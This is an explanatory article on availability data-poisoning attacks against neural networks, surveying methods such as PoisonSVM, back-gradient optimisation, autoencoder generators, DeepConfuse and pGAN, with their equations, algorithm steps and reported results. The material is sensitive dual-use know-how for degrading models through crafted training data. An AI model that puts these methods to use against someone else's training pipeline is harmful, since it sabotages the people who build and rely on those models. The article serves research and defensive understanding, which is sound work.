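# Generator-based, game-theoretic and gradient-canceling availability attacks on neural networks

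## What an availability attack is, and why deep networks were hard to attack

An availability attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training data to reduce the model's overall accuracy, rather than to cause mistakes on particular inputs. Researchers also call this indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning. The word "availability" comes from computer security, where a service that no longer does its job counts as unavailable even if it is still running.

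Suppose a company trains a program to read handwritten digits using 42,000 labelled images, and the program reads 98 out of 100 new digits correctly. Now suppose an attacker adds 1,260 doctored images before training starts, and the resulting program reads only 90 out of 100 correctly. The model trained on the poisoned data is called the victim, as is whoever trains it, and the loss of 8 percentage points is called the accuracy drop.

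Targeted and backdoor attacks are also forms of poisoning, but they have different aims. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen test examples and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack makes the model err whenever a trigger appears in the input, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes both as attacks on a model's integrity. Availability attacks are scored only by accuracy on ordinary inputs, but that accuracy can stay high under a targeted or backdoor attack, which is why *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) scores backdoors by a separate success rate.

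Early availability attacks worked against small, mathematically simple models but mostly failed against deep neural networks. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tabulated earlier attacks by victim model in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. Every indiscriminate attack in the table was against a Bayes classifier, a support vector machine or a linear model, and the only attacks on deep networks were targeted ones. Researchers have tried to close this gap with networks that generate poison in bulk, a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim's training responds, and poison designed to hold training at a bad model chosen in advance.

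### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add points to the training set but cannot change or remove the points already there. This fits a victim who scrapes the web or takes submissions from users. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) also assumes that the attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure, but has not seen the test data. These assumptions favor the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but kept the assumption because it gives a worst case and because a real attacker could collect similar data instead. An attacker who does not know the victim's model can train a substitute, called a surrogate.

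Attacks also differ in whether the attacker must control the labels. The attack by Biggio and colleagues requires this, but they pointed out that an attacker may not have that control. For example, a spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. Clean-label poison avoids the problem by keeping the original labels and changing only the inputs.

Published results also come from two easily confused settings. In the setting just described, the attacker adds a few poisoned points to a clean training set and leaves the existing data unchanged. In the other, the attacker can alter every training image slightly, usually by too little to see. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines poisoning as this kind of bounded change, and its symbol $\epsilon_p$ is the largest change allowed to any coordinate of an input. It does not measure how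 many images the attacker controls.

Perturbing all the training data does far more damage than adding a few perturbed images. Lu and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a method from the literature on "unlearnable examples", which aims to stop outsiders from training on one's data. With every training image perturbed, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, fell from 94.95% to 19.93%. With 80% of the images perturbed and the rest clean, it was still 86.85%. When they only added perturbed images, 3 for every 100 clean ones, accuracy fell by 0.19 percentage points. So a method's success when it perturbs all the data is very weak evidence that it would work for an attacker who can supply only a few percent of the data.

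### Counting the poison

The poison budget ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points. The poisoned share λ is the fraction of poison in the final mixture:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_{tr}|}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ is the poison. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Lu and colleagues set aside 18,000 of them for the attacker to measure damage on, leaving 42,000. A 3% budget is therefore 1,260 poisoned images in a mixture of 43,260, or λ ≈ 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, the same 70/30 split leaves 35,000 clean images, so the budget is 1,050.

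At these levels the two numbers barely differ, but at ε = 100% the poisoned share is only half. Theoretical work tends to need λ. For example, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats the victim's data as a blend with weight 1 − λ on the clean distribution and λ on the poison. Papers differ in which figure they quote, so 60 points added to 1,000 can correctly appear as either "6%" or "less than 6%".

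### The optimization problem

Write $w$ for the model's parameters and $L(D, w)$ for its loss on a data set $D$, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. The attacker wants poison that makes the loss on held-out validation data $D_v$ as large as possible after the victim has trained:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

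This is a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the solution of another one. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker uses $D_v$ as a proxy for the unseen test set.

The natural way to attack the outer problem is gradient ascent: work out how the validation loss changes with each pixel of the poison, then move the pixels accordingly. Done naively, this goes nowhere. The expression $L(D_v, w)$ contains validation images and parameters and no poison whatsoever, so if $w$ stays fixed, the derivative with respect to $D_p$ is exactly zero. Poison affects the validation loss only by changing where training ends up. The chain rule makes that route explicit:

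$$\frac{d L(D_v, w_*)}{d D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial w_*} \cdot \frac{d w_*}{d D_p}$$

The first factor is easy to compute because it is the ordinary gradient that any deep-learning library provides. The difficult term is $dw_*/dD_p$, which measures how the trained parameters shift when the poison changes slightly. For a neural network, no formula gives $w_*$ in terms of the data, but $w_*$ satisfies a condition that is enough to calculate this derivative.

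At a minimum of the training loss the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. If one poisoned input $x_p$ moves a little and training settles again, the gradient must still be zero, so the change caused directly by moving $x_p$ and the change caused by the shift in $w_*$ have to cancel. Differentiating the condition and solving for the shift gives

$$\frac{d w_*}{d x_p} = -H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w \, \partial x_p}$$

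where $L$ is now the training loss and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters.

A one-parameter model illustrates the formula. Let training choose the number $w$ that minimizes half the sum of squared distances to $n$ clean numbers and one poisoned number $p$. The minimizer $w_*$ is the average of all $n+1$ numbers, so raising $p$ by one unit raises $w_*$ by $1/(n+1)$. The formula gives the same result, since the Hessian is $n+1$ and the mixed derivative is −1. In a model with many parameters, the Hessian also describes how strongly the data constrains the model in each direction. A poisoned point can shift the parameters most along directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

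### Exact conditions for support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues applied this idea to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its training problem is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum, and a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions characterizes the solution. Under these conditions, the training points fall into three groups: points on the margin, points on the wrong side of it, and points that don't affect the solution. As long as no point changes group, the classifier changes smoothly as the poison moves, and the matrix to invert involves only the points on the margin.

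The attack, PoisonSVM, first copies a training image from one class and gives it the other class's label. It then retrains the classifier, computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the copied image, moves the image a tiny fixed distance along that gradient, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be tiny because a long one could push a point into another group and invalidate the equations.

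On pairs of MNIST digits with 100 training images, one such point, a budget of 1%, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs that Biggio and colleagues displayed. They picked those runs as examples. Over repeated runs with several points, the variance was high, which they attributed to the small samples. Still, the optimized point did far more harm than the flipped label it started from.

Deep networks lack nearly all the properties this attack depends on. Their loss is non-convex, so two training runs from different random starting weights can end at quite different parameters with about the same loss, and the derivative above applies only near one of them. The Hessian may not be invertible, and it is also far too big. For a modest network of 450,000 parameters, it has about 200 billion entries, which take up some 800 gigabytes in single precision, and the time to invert a matrix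 grows with the cube of its width.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to compute the attack when the Hessian is too large to invert directly. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training point were given slightly more weight. Applying it to a change in a training image gives the formula above, and Koh and Liang noted that the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on support vector machines. They added a faster way to compute it, which requires only the product of $H^{-1}$ with one particular vector rather than $H^{-1}$ itself. Iterative methods can approximate that product using only multiplications of $H$ by a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

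Their derivation assumes a strictly convex loss. For networks, they made the Hessian invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal (damping), and tested the method on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. The predicted and actual effects of removing single training points had a correlation of 0.86.

They also attacked Inception v3, a large image network, on a task of telling dogs from fish. They ran a separate attack for each of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of them, and altering ten flipped all but one. These attacks aimed at chosen test images, not at accuracy in general. Training also adjusted only the top layer and left the rest frozen, so the victim was a logistic regression, a convex model, on fixed features rather than a deep network trained in full.

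Influence estimates get worse with networks that train all their layers. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared estimated influence with the effect of retraining. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 the correlation fell less, from 0.69 for LeNet, a small early network, to 0.36 for ResNet-50. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also made a large difference. In a tiny network trained on the Iris flower data, removing it lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

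The cause is less settled. Basu and colleagues attribute it partly to sharper curvature in deeper and wider networks, but *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian does not tend to grow with width. A recent textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still lists non-convexity and the conditioning of the Hessian as limits on the method, but considers it a useful diagnostic. An attacker can also tolerate some error, because ranking individual training points correctly requires more accuracy than finding a direction that raises the validation loss. The poor correlations therefore make influence-based poisoning of deep networks doubtful but do not rule it out.

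### Differentiating through the training run

The inverse-Hessian formula holds only where the training gradient is zero, and people usually stop training a deep network before the gradient reaches zero. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* by replacing the inner problem with a fixed number $T$ of gradient-descent steps and differentiating through those steps.

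The computation runs backwards from the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters $w_T$. At each earlier step, it adds that step's contribution to the gradient with respect to the poisoned input and updates the gradient with respect to the parameters. Both need only products of second-derivative matrices with vectors. Storing every intermediate set of parameters would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers them by adding back what each descent step subtracted. This back-gradient attack needs smooth, reversible training steps, but it does not need convexity or a converged model. A small number of steps can be enough. For logistic regression on MNIST, 60 steps sufficed, and 60 poisoned points among 1,000 clean ones nearly doubled the error.

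Muñoz-González and colleagues then tried a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters and updated all of its layers. They used 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and crafted 10 poisoned points. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly, while the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. The experiment, which they presented as a proof of concept, is weak evidence that deep networks resist poisoning, because it used only 10 poisoned points, three easy classes and five random splits. The result was still discouraging, because the method was designed to attack deep networks.

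Scaling the experiment up was impractical because the attack optimizes one point at a time while holding the others fixed, and each step requires another round of training and a backward pass. Increasing the experiment from 10 points among 1,000 images to 1,260 among 42,000 requires 126 times as many points and 42 times as much data per training step, or roughly 5,000 times the work if each point needs as many steps as before. When Lu and colleagues ran the attack on full MNIST against a convolutional network, it took about three months of computing time. Optimizing points one at a time also prevents the attack from coordinating them. Biggio and colleagues had already listed optimizing many points jointly as future work in 2012.

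### Larger training sets are harder to poison

The best-known results for PoisonSVM used 100 training images, and those for the back-gradient attack used at most 1,000. To check whether the results depended on such small training sets, Lu and colleagues ran both attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, varying the number of clean images while keeping the poisoning budget at 3%. Both attacks weakened as the training set grew, even though the amount of poison grew in proportion, from 3 points for 100 images to about 390 for all 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s.

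Koh and Liang's reason for expecting larger training sets to be harder to attack probably explains this better than simple dilution does. Their poison worked by pushing the model to overfit along directions in which the training data varies little, and a larger sample leaves fewer such directions. Placing hundreds of points one by one may also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Dilution is a less likely explanation because, in the averaging example above, moving all the poisoned points by one unit shifts the average by λ, whatever the size of the data set.

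Either way, this changes how to interpret the early successes. The attacks weakened even on telling 1s from 7s, which is about as easy as image classification gets. Part of the apparent difference between convex models and deep networks was therefore due to training on a hundred images in one case and tens of thousands in the other. A percentage budget means little without the size of the clean set, so Lu and colleagues used the complete training sets in their comparisons.

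### A fair test

The damage from an attack should be measured on a newly trained model. The surrogate usually trains for only a few steps between changes to the poison, so its accuracy at the end of the attack may be low simply from undertraining. Lu and colleagues first train a model on the clean data and record its test accuracy. They then run the attack, freeze the poison, discard the surrogate, and train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, with the same settings as the clean run. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two models' test accuracies. In their MNIST experiments, both models trained for 100 epochs (passes over the data) at the same learning rate, so undertraining could not be mistaken for the effect of poisoning.

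The hard part of an availability attack is that the victim trains from scratch. The victim's network starts from random weights that the attacker does not know and may converge far from the surrogate's solution, so the poison has to work there as well. Studies of influence functions often save time by continuing from parameters that have already converged, and Basu and colleagues found this close enough to full retraining when a single point changes. Testing an availability attack this way would leave out the difficulty of unknown starting weights. On MNIST, accuracy is measured on 10,000 test images, so a drop of one percentage point means 100 more misclassified digits.

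## Poison made by an autoencoder

An attack that optimizes images directly has to find a value for every pixel of every poisoned image. At a 3% budget on MNIST, that means 1,260 images of 784 pixels each, or about 988,000 numbers, and the total grows with the budget. With a generator, the attacker instead optimizes the weights of a single network. The attacker feeds ordinary training images into the network, uses the output as poison, and adjusts the weights to make the output more damaging.

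The generator is usually an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower middle layer. This layer forces the network to keep an image's main structure and discard some detail. An autoencoder that can already copy digits therefore starts the attack by producing images that look like digits. A typical small one for MNIST, with layers of 784, 200, 200 and 784 units, has about 355,000 weights, whether the attacker wants ten poisoned images or 42,000.

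The larger saving comes from sharing these weights across all the images, so a gradient step on them changes what the network does to every image rather than improving just one. A trained generator can also turn a new image into poison in one forward pass, without further optimization. However, all the poison has to come from one function of the inputs, which may rule out the most damaging set of images.

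### Using the target's loss to train the generator

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, compared a generator with direct optimization of the image. Their attacker knows the target network's structure and exact weights and can insert any image with any label. The intended targets are devices that keep retraining on the data they collect.

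Their direct gradient method starts from a trained network and a training image with a wrong label, such as a 5 labelled as a 6. The network takes one training step on this image:

$$w' = w - \alpha \, \nabla_w \ell(x_p, y_p;\, w)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example, $y_p$ is the false label and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The attacker measures the loss of the updated network on a group of clean images and works out how changing each pixel of $x_p$ would affect it. That depends on

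$$\frac{dw'}{dx_p} = -\alpha \, \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w \, \partial x_p}$$

This is the earlier formula for $dw_*/dx_p$ with the learning rate in place of the inverse Hessian. The substitution removes the part of the calculation that takes the most compute, but the result describes the effect of only one training step rather than of training to convergence.

Yang and colleagues thought even the remaining mixed derivative was too hard to compute, so they estimated the gradient numerically. They changed one pixel slightly, measured the change in the loss, and repeated this for every other pixel. Each round takes 784 measurements on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats the process until the loss levels off.

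In the generative method, an autoencoder produces a poisoned image and the target network takes a training step on it. The attacker then runs clean images through the updated network and sends the loss and its gradients back to the autoencoder. The gradients that update the autoencoder are weighted by a reward based on whether the loss has risen since the previous round. Each round needs only one update of the target network. Yang and colleagues call the target a "discriminator", but unlike the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, it does not classify images as real or fake.

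The gradients sent back are a questionable guide because the published algorithm takes them with respect to the clean images, not the poisoned one. They indicate how to alter a clean image so that the network misclassifies it, not how to alter a poisoned image so that training on it harms the network. Yang and colleagues say the method calculates the second derivative implicitly, but it seems closer to trial and error guided by the reward.

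### How much faster, and how much weaker

The MNIST target was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units and a clean accuracy of 96.82%. The CIFAR-10 target was LeNet, with a clean accuracy of 71.20%. Each attack used a single poisoned image. The table gives the average time to make that image and the target's lowest accuracy, for three sizes of the clean group used to measure the loss.

| Data set | Clean images in group | Time, direct | Time, generator | Speed-up | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, generator |
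|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4.18 s | 3.84 s | 1.09× | 9.67% | 16.41% |
| MNIST | 100 | 36.18 s | 3.41 s | 10.61× | 9.64% | 17.03% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 345.85 s | 3.88 s | 89.14× | 8.84% | 16.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 259.60 s | 12.56 s | 20.67× | 20.81% | 23.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 580.70 s | 11.69 s | 49.67× | 20.91% | 20.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,447.8 s | 14.40 s | 239.38× | 20.51% | 20.74% |

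The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the generator as up to 239 times faster. This is the largest speed-up among six results, and the smallest is 9%. The survey also gives the "accuracy degradation" as 91.1% for the direct method and 83.4% for the generator. These figures are error rates after the attack, not accuracy drops, since they match 100 minus the final MNIST accuracies of 8.84% and 16.59%. The actual drops are 88.0 and 80.2 percentage points on MNIST, and 50.7 and 50.5 on CIFAR-10 with the same group size.

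The speed-up also depends on a slow baseline. The direct method measures pixels one at a time, so it has to run the whole clean group through the network thousands of times, and it slows down as the group grows. Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient for all the pixels together by multiplying the mixed derivative by a vector, and the back-gradient attack, also from 2017, relied on such products. If the direct method did the same, the generator's advantage for a single image would probably be far smaller.

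The accuracy figures are even harder to carry over to ordinary training. One image can lower accuracy by 88 points because the target updates its weights on that image alone. Even the starting image, with a false label and no optimization, cut MNIST accuracy to about 70% in one setting. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that regular retraining of a much larger network could weaken the attack. They did not train a new model on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so their experiment doesn't measure how far accuracy would fall at a given poison budget. It does show that a generator can do nearly as much damage as direct optimization under the same conditions.

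False labels also make this poison easy to spot. In tests on MNIST, Yang and colleagues found that every poisoned image produced a higher loss than any normal image, so a victim who monitored the loss could notice the attack.

### DeepConfuse: small noise on every image

In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) kept the labels correct and changed the images only slightly. Their method, DeepConfuse, trains an autoencoder-like network to output noise, which the attacker adds to the original image. They had in mind an organization that must release its data for peer assessment or research but does not want the recipients to build a useful model from it. Such an organization controls the whole data set, so it can modify every image.

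Write $r$ for the largest change allowed to any pixel and $h_\xi(x)$ for the output of the generator just before its final activation, where $\xi$ stands for the generator's weights. The noise is

$$g_\xi(x) = r \tanh\big(h_\xi(x)\big)$$

Since the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, the noise stays within the bound whatever the weights are. Feng and colleagues set $r$ to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for a small subset of ImageNet and 0.032 for CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the CIFAR-10 bound is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and the MNIST bound is nearly a third of the range from black to white.

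In their notation the bound is ε, but it limits the change to each image and is not a poison budget. DeepConfuse modifies every image, so the poisoned share λ is 100% and no clean images are left to divide by. The optimization problem has no clean training data in it either:

$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(x, y;\, w_*(\xi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_*(\xi) \in \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(x + g_\xi(x),\, y;\, w\big)$$

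The victim trains only on noisy images, and the attacker wants it to fail on clean ones.

To solve this, DeepConfuse trains a surrogate classifier, which Feng and colleagues call an imaginary victim. The obvious approach is to alternate, with one training step for the classifier and then one for the generator. Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged this way, so they separated the two. One round of their algorithm runs as follows:

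1. Give the classifier new random weights.
2. Train it on noisy images while the generator stays fixed, and record the classifier's weights $w_i$ and the batch of images at every step.
3. Go back through the record. At each step, calculate where one training step on the current generator's noise would take the classifier:

$$w' = w_i - \alpha \, \nabla_w \ell\big(x + g_\xi(x),\, y;\, w_i\big)$$

4. Measure the loss of $w'$ on the clean versions of the same images, and change the generator's weights to increase it.

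Step 3 is called a pseudo-update because the classifier never moves to $w'$. The step makes the clean loss depend on the generator's weights. Like the direct gradient method, it accounts for only the next training step, whereas the back-gradient attack differentiates through the whole run. DeepConfuse partly compensates for this by repeating the one-step calculation at every stage of training, from random weights to a finished classifier.

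Recording a full set of weights at every step takes a lot of memory. The memory-saving variant makes a copy of the generator at the start of each round. At every step, the pseudo-update trains the copy, and the classifier then takes its real training step on noise from the original. At the end of the round, the copy's weights replace the original's. The classifier still trains against one fixed generator throughout a round, but no weights have to be recorded at each step. Separating the updates is an idea Feng and colleagues took from reinforcement learning, where a slowly changing second network often stabilizes training. Both versions still require a lot of computation, since the experiments used 500 rounds and each round trains a classifier from scratch.

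### What the victims learned

The MNIST classifier trained on noisy images had 0.25% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 99.32% after normal training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On the ImageNet subset, which had two classes, bulbul (a bird) and jellyfish, it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%. That last result is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its standard deviation over the ten repetitions was 11 points, on a test set of only 100 images.

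The MNIST classifier's accuracy was 0.25%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. A classifier that is wrong this often must have learned a consistent but false rule. Feng and colleagues could also choose the rule. When they trained the generator to make classifiers read each digit as the next one up, 79.7% of predictions followed that pattern.

Given only the noise generated for test images, without the images themselves, the classifiers predicted the right class 95.15% of the time on MNIST, 93.00% on the ImageNet subset and 72.98% on CIFAR-10. The generator had, in effect, encoded each image's label in noise that was easier to learn than the picture. Clean test images lack this noise, so a classifier that relies on it fails on them.

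Later work supports this explanation. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) trained a linear network, which can learn only very simple patterns, on the noise from a newer generator. The network reached 98.92% training accuracy, compared with 47.99% on clean images.

As expected from such a simple code, the noise affects many kinds of model. Feng and colleagues found that noise made with one convolutional network also ruined the training of larger and smaller networks, a random forest and a support vector machine on MNIST, and several standard image networks on CIFAR-10. In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) reran DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracies between 20.56% and 29.02% on five modern networks that all score above 91% with clean data. An attacker who modifies all the training data therefore does not need to know the victim's architecture.

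The size of the noise matters more. On MNIST, the damage rose sharply only once the bound $r$ passed 0.15.

### When some of the images stay clean

A model that can minimize its loss by using the noise gets little training signal to learn what the images show. Clean images in the training set provide that signal because they don't contain the noise. Feng and colleagues varied the share of modified images and plotted the results without tabulating them, but later studies of similar methods report numbers.

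Lu and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the share of images modified, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a simplified form of their own game-based attack with no explicit limit on the noise. Accuracy was 94.95% with clean data, 93.22% with 20% of the images modified, 91.85% with 60%, and still 85.77% with 80%. Modifying the remaining 20% as well reduced it to 16.65%.

The same pattern appears across very different designs. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested eight methods on CIFAR-10, where a clean ResNet-18 scored 92.11%. Accuracy ranged from 91.48% to 92.96% with 10% of the images modified, from 88.74% to 90.62% with half modified, and from 70.37% to 82.47% with 90% modified.

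Even these modest drops overstate what the noise does. Modifying an image also takes a clean image away, and a model trained on less clean data is less accurate anyway. To isolate the effect of the noise, one has to compare the mixed data with the clean part alone. That comparison also matches the setting in which an attacker only adds data: if a share λ of the images is modified, the remaining clean images have received poison at a budget of λ/(1 − λ). Liu, Chen and Zhang trained both models for their own method:

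| Share modified (λ) | Equivalent budget (ε) | Accuracy, clean part alone | Accuracy, clean part plus modified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 90.83% | 92.33% |
| 30% | 43% | 90.87% | 91.97% |
| 50% | 100% | 87.69% | 89.73% |
| 80% | 400% | 80.04% | 83.10% |
| 90% | 900% | 68.78% | 74.81% |

In every row, adding the modified images made the model more accurate. They are disastrous as the whole training set but act as a weak supplement to clean data.

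Liu, Chen and Zhang explain this through gradients. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the loss on the clean images and $g_p$ the average gradient on the modified ones. To first order, a training step with learning rate η changes the clean loss by

$$-\eta \left[ (1-\lambda)\,\|g_c\|^2 + \lambda \, g_c \cdot g_p \right]$$

They assume that the two gradients are perpendicular and report that their experiments confirm this. The second term is then zero, and the clean loss keeps falling at 1 − λ times its normal rate. With a budget of 3%, that is 97% of the normal rate, so the poison barely slows learning. To stop the clean loss from falling at all, the poison's gradient would need a component that opposes the clean gradient and is 1/ε times as long, or about 33 times at this budget. Noise that is easy to learn doesn't produce such a gradient, because once the model has learned the code, its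 loss on those images is low and their gradients are usually small.

Direct evidence at a small budget supports this. The 3% test by Lu and colleagues used error-minimizing noise, which changes each image so that the model's loss on it is already low. This encourages the model to associate the noise with the label. The noise lowered accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points on ResNet-18 and by 0.44 on a small convolutional network. Flipping the labels of the same number of images, which requires no optimization, lowered accuracy by 0.16 and 0.45 points respectively, so at this budget the noise was about as harmful as crude mislabelling. DeepConfuse was not part of that test, but its noise works through the same kind of shortcut, so there is little reason to expect a much larger effect.

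### Newer generators and the exceptions

Liu, Wang and Gao say that a main obstacle to using these methods in practice is that they depend on an extremely high poisoning ratio. Their generator, GUE, limits its noise in the same way as DeepConfuse and reduces ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.25%, compared with 22.74% for DeepConfuse in the same test. They also report that a generator trained on only 60% of the images still reduced the victim's accuracy to about 20%.

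The generator was trained on 60% of the data and then added noise to the entire training set. The experiment shows that the generator works on images it has not seen before, so a data owner can protect new images with little computation as they arrive. It does not show that the victim fails when some of its data is clean. Other recent work has extended generators to new kinds of data and labels. For example, *MUGEN* (2026), a paper on graphs, describes MTL-UE, a generator for images with multiple labels.

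Studies from 2025 and 2026 that vary the share of modified data mostly find small effects. Compared with clean training, the method proposed in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) slightly lowered accuracy when 10% to 30% of the data was modified and raised it at the other shares tested. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that models trained on a mix of clean and modified images effectively ignored the modified ones.

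The latter paper also reports a case where modifying a tenth of the data does serious harm. When the noise covered every bird in CIFAR-10 and no other class, accuracy on birds fell to nearly zero, while the other classes were largely unaffected. Since birds make up a tenth of the test set, that would lower overall accuracy by roughly nine points. But the attack works only because no clean birds remain, and an attacker who can only add images cannot remove the clean ones.

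*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) provides a stronger exception. Training on the clean half of a data set gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the modified half reduced it to 69.68%. Small-looking changes to images can therefore interfere with learning from clean data, although the modified half is equivalent to a budget of 100%, more than 30 times the 3% that Lu and colleagues allow.

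Autoencoders might still be a way to make poison for small budgets. DeepConfuse optimizes its noise for a victim trained only on poisoned images, so its objective doesn't reward noise that still works when clean data is present. Lu and colleagues kept the autoencoder in their total-gradient attack but included the clean training set in the victim's loss.

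## Poison made by a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a second network that tests whether the generated images, taken as a group, look like real data. Neither autoencoder attack has such a test for its poisoned images. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker no way to control this resemblance, and DeepConfuse only limits how far each pixel may change.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 as a way to produce realistic synthetic data. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. The two networks train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. If training succeeds completely, the generated images follow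 the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim, and called the result pGAN. It was meant to fix two problems with the back-gradient attack, which Muñoz-González had also worked on. That attack is too slow for deep networks with large training sets, and it does nothing to stop the poisoned points from becoming outliers that a filter can remove. The pGAN attacker knows the victim's data, model and loss function, can set every pixel, and chooses the labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues, like Biggio and colleagues, called this much knowledge unrealistic but assumed it to study the worst case.

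### Three networks, two objectives

The attacker first chooses a label for the poison. In the main MNIST experiment, the victim had to tell 3s from 5s, and the attacker chose 5. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$, which the attacker labels 5. The discriminator $D$ compares these images with genuine 5s only, while the classifier $C$ trains on them together with genuine images of every class. pGAN is not a clean-label attack, because the poison starts from noise rather than a real image and so has no original label to keep.

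The discriminator's objective is the usual one for a GAN:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real image of the chosen class. A discriminator that gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1 has $V \approx -0.21$. If it assigns 0.5 to every image, $V$ falls to about −1.39. Training the discriminator therefore raises $V$, and training the generator lowers it.

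The classifier's objective is its ordinary training loss with a minus sign:

$$W = -\Big(\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(G(z), y_p)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x, y)\big]\Big)$$

In this formula $y_p$ is the poison's label and λ is the poisoned share of the data that the classifier sees while the attacker trains the generator. The share that later goes into the victim's training set can be different. The full problem combines the two objectives:

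$$\min_{G} \max_{D,\,C} \; \alpha V + (1-\alpha) W$$

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the learning rate in the earlier formulas. At α = 1, the generator's objective excludes the classifier, leaving an ordinary GAN that imitates genuine 5s. At α = 0, it excludes the discriminator, and only the permitted range of pixel values limits what the poison can look like.

Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with a logistic regression classifier and two overlapping clouds of points in the plane. At α = 1, the poison covered the same area as the class it imitated. At α = 0.2, it had shifted towards the overlap between the classes but still mostly resembled genuine data. At α = 0, it landed far from the overlap. They then added 8 poisoned points to 40 genuine ones and trained a new classifier. The α = 0 poison was very effective, but any weight on the discriminator greatly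 reduced the damage. With only two features and a simple model, an inconspicuous point cannot move the boundary much.

### Training the generator

Each round of training updates the discriminator four times, the classifier four times and the generator once. The extra updates keep the discriminator and classifier close to their best response to the current poison. All three networks start from their weights at the end of the previous round, so pGAN never trains a classifier from scratch during the attack, whereas DeepConfuse does so in every round.

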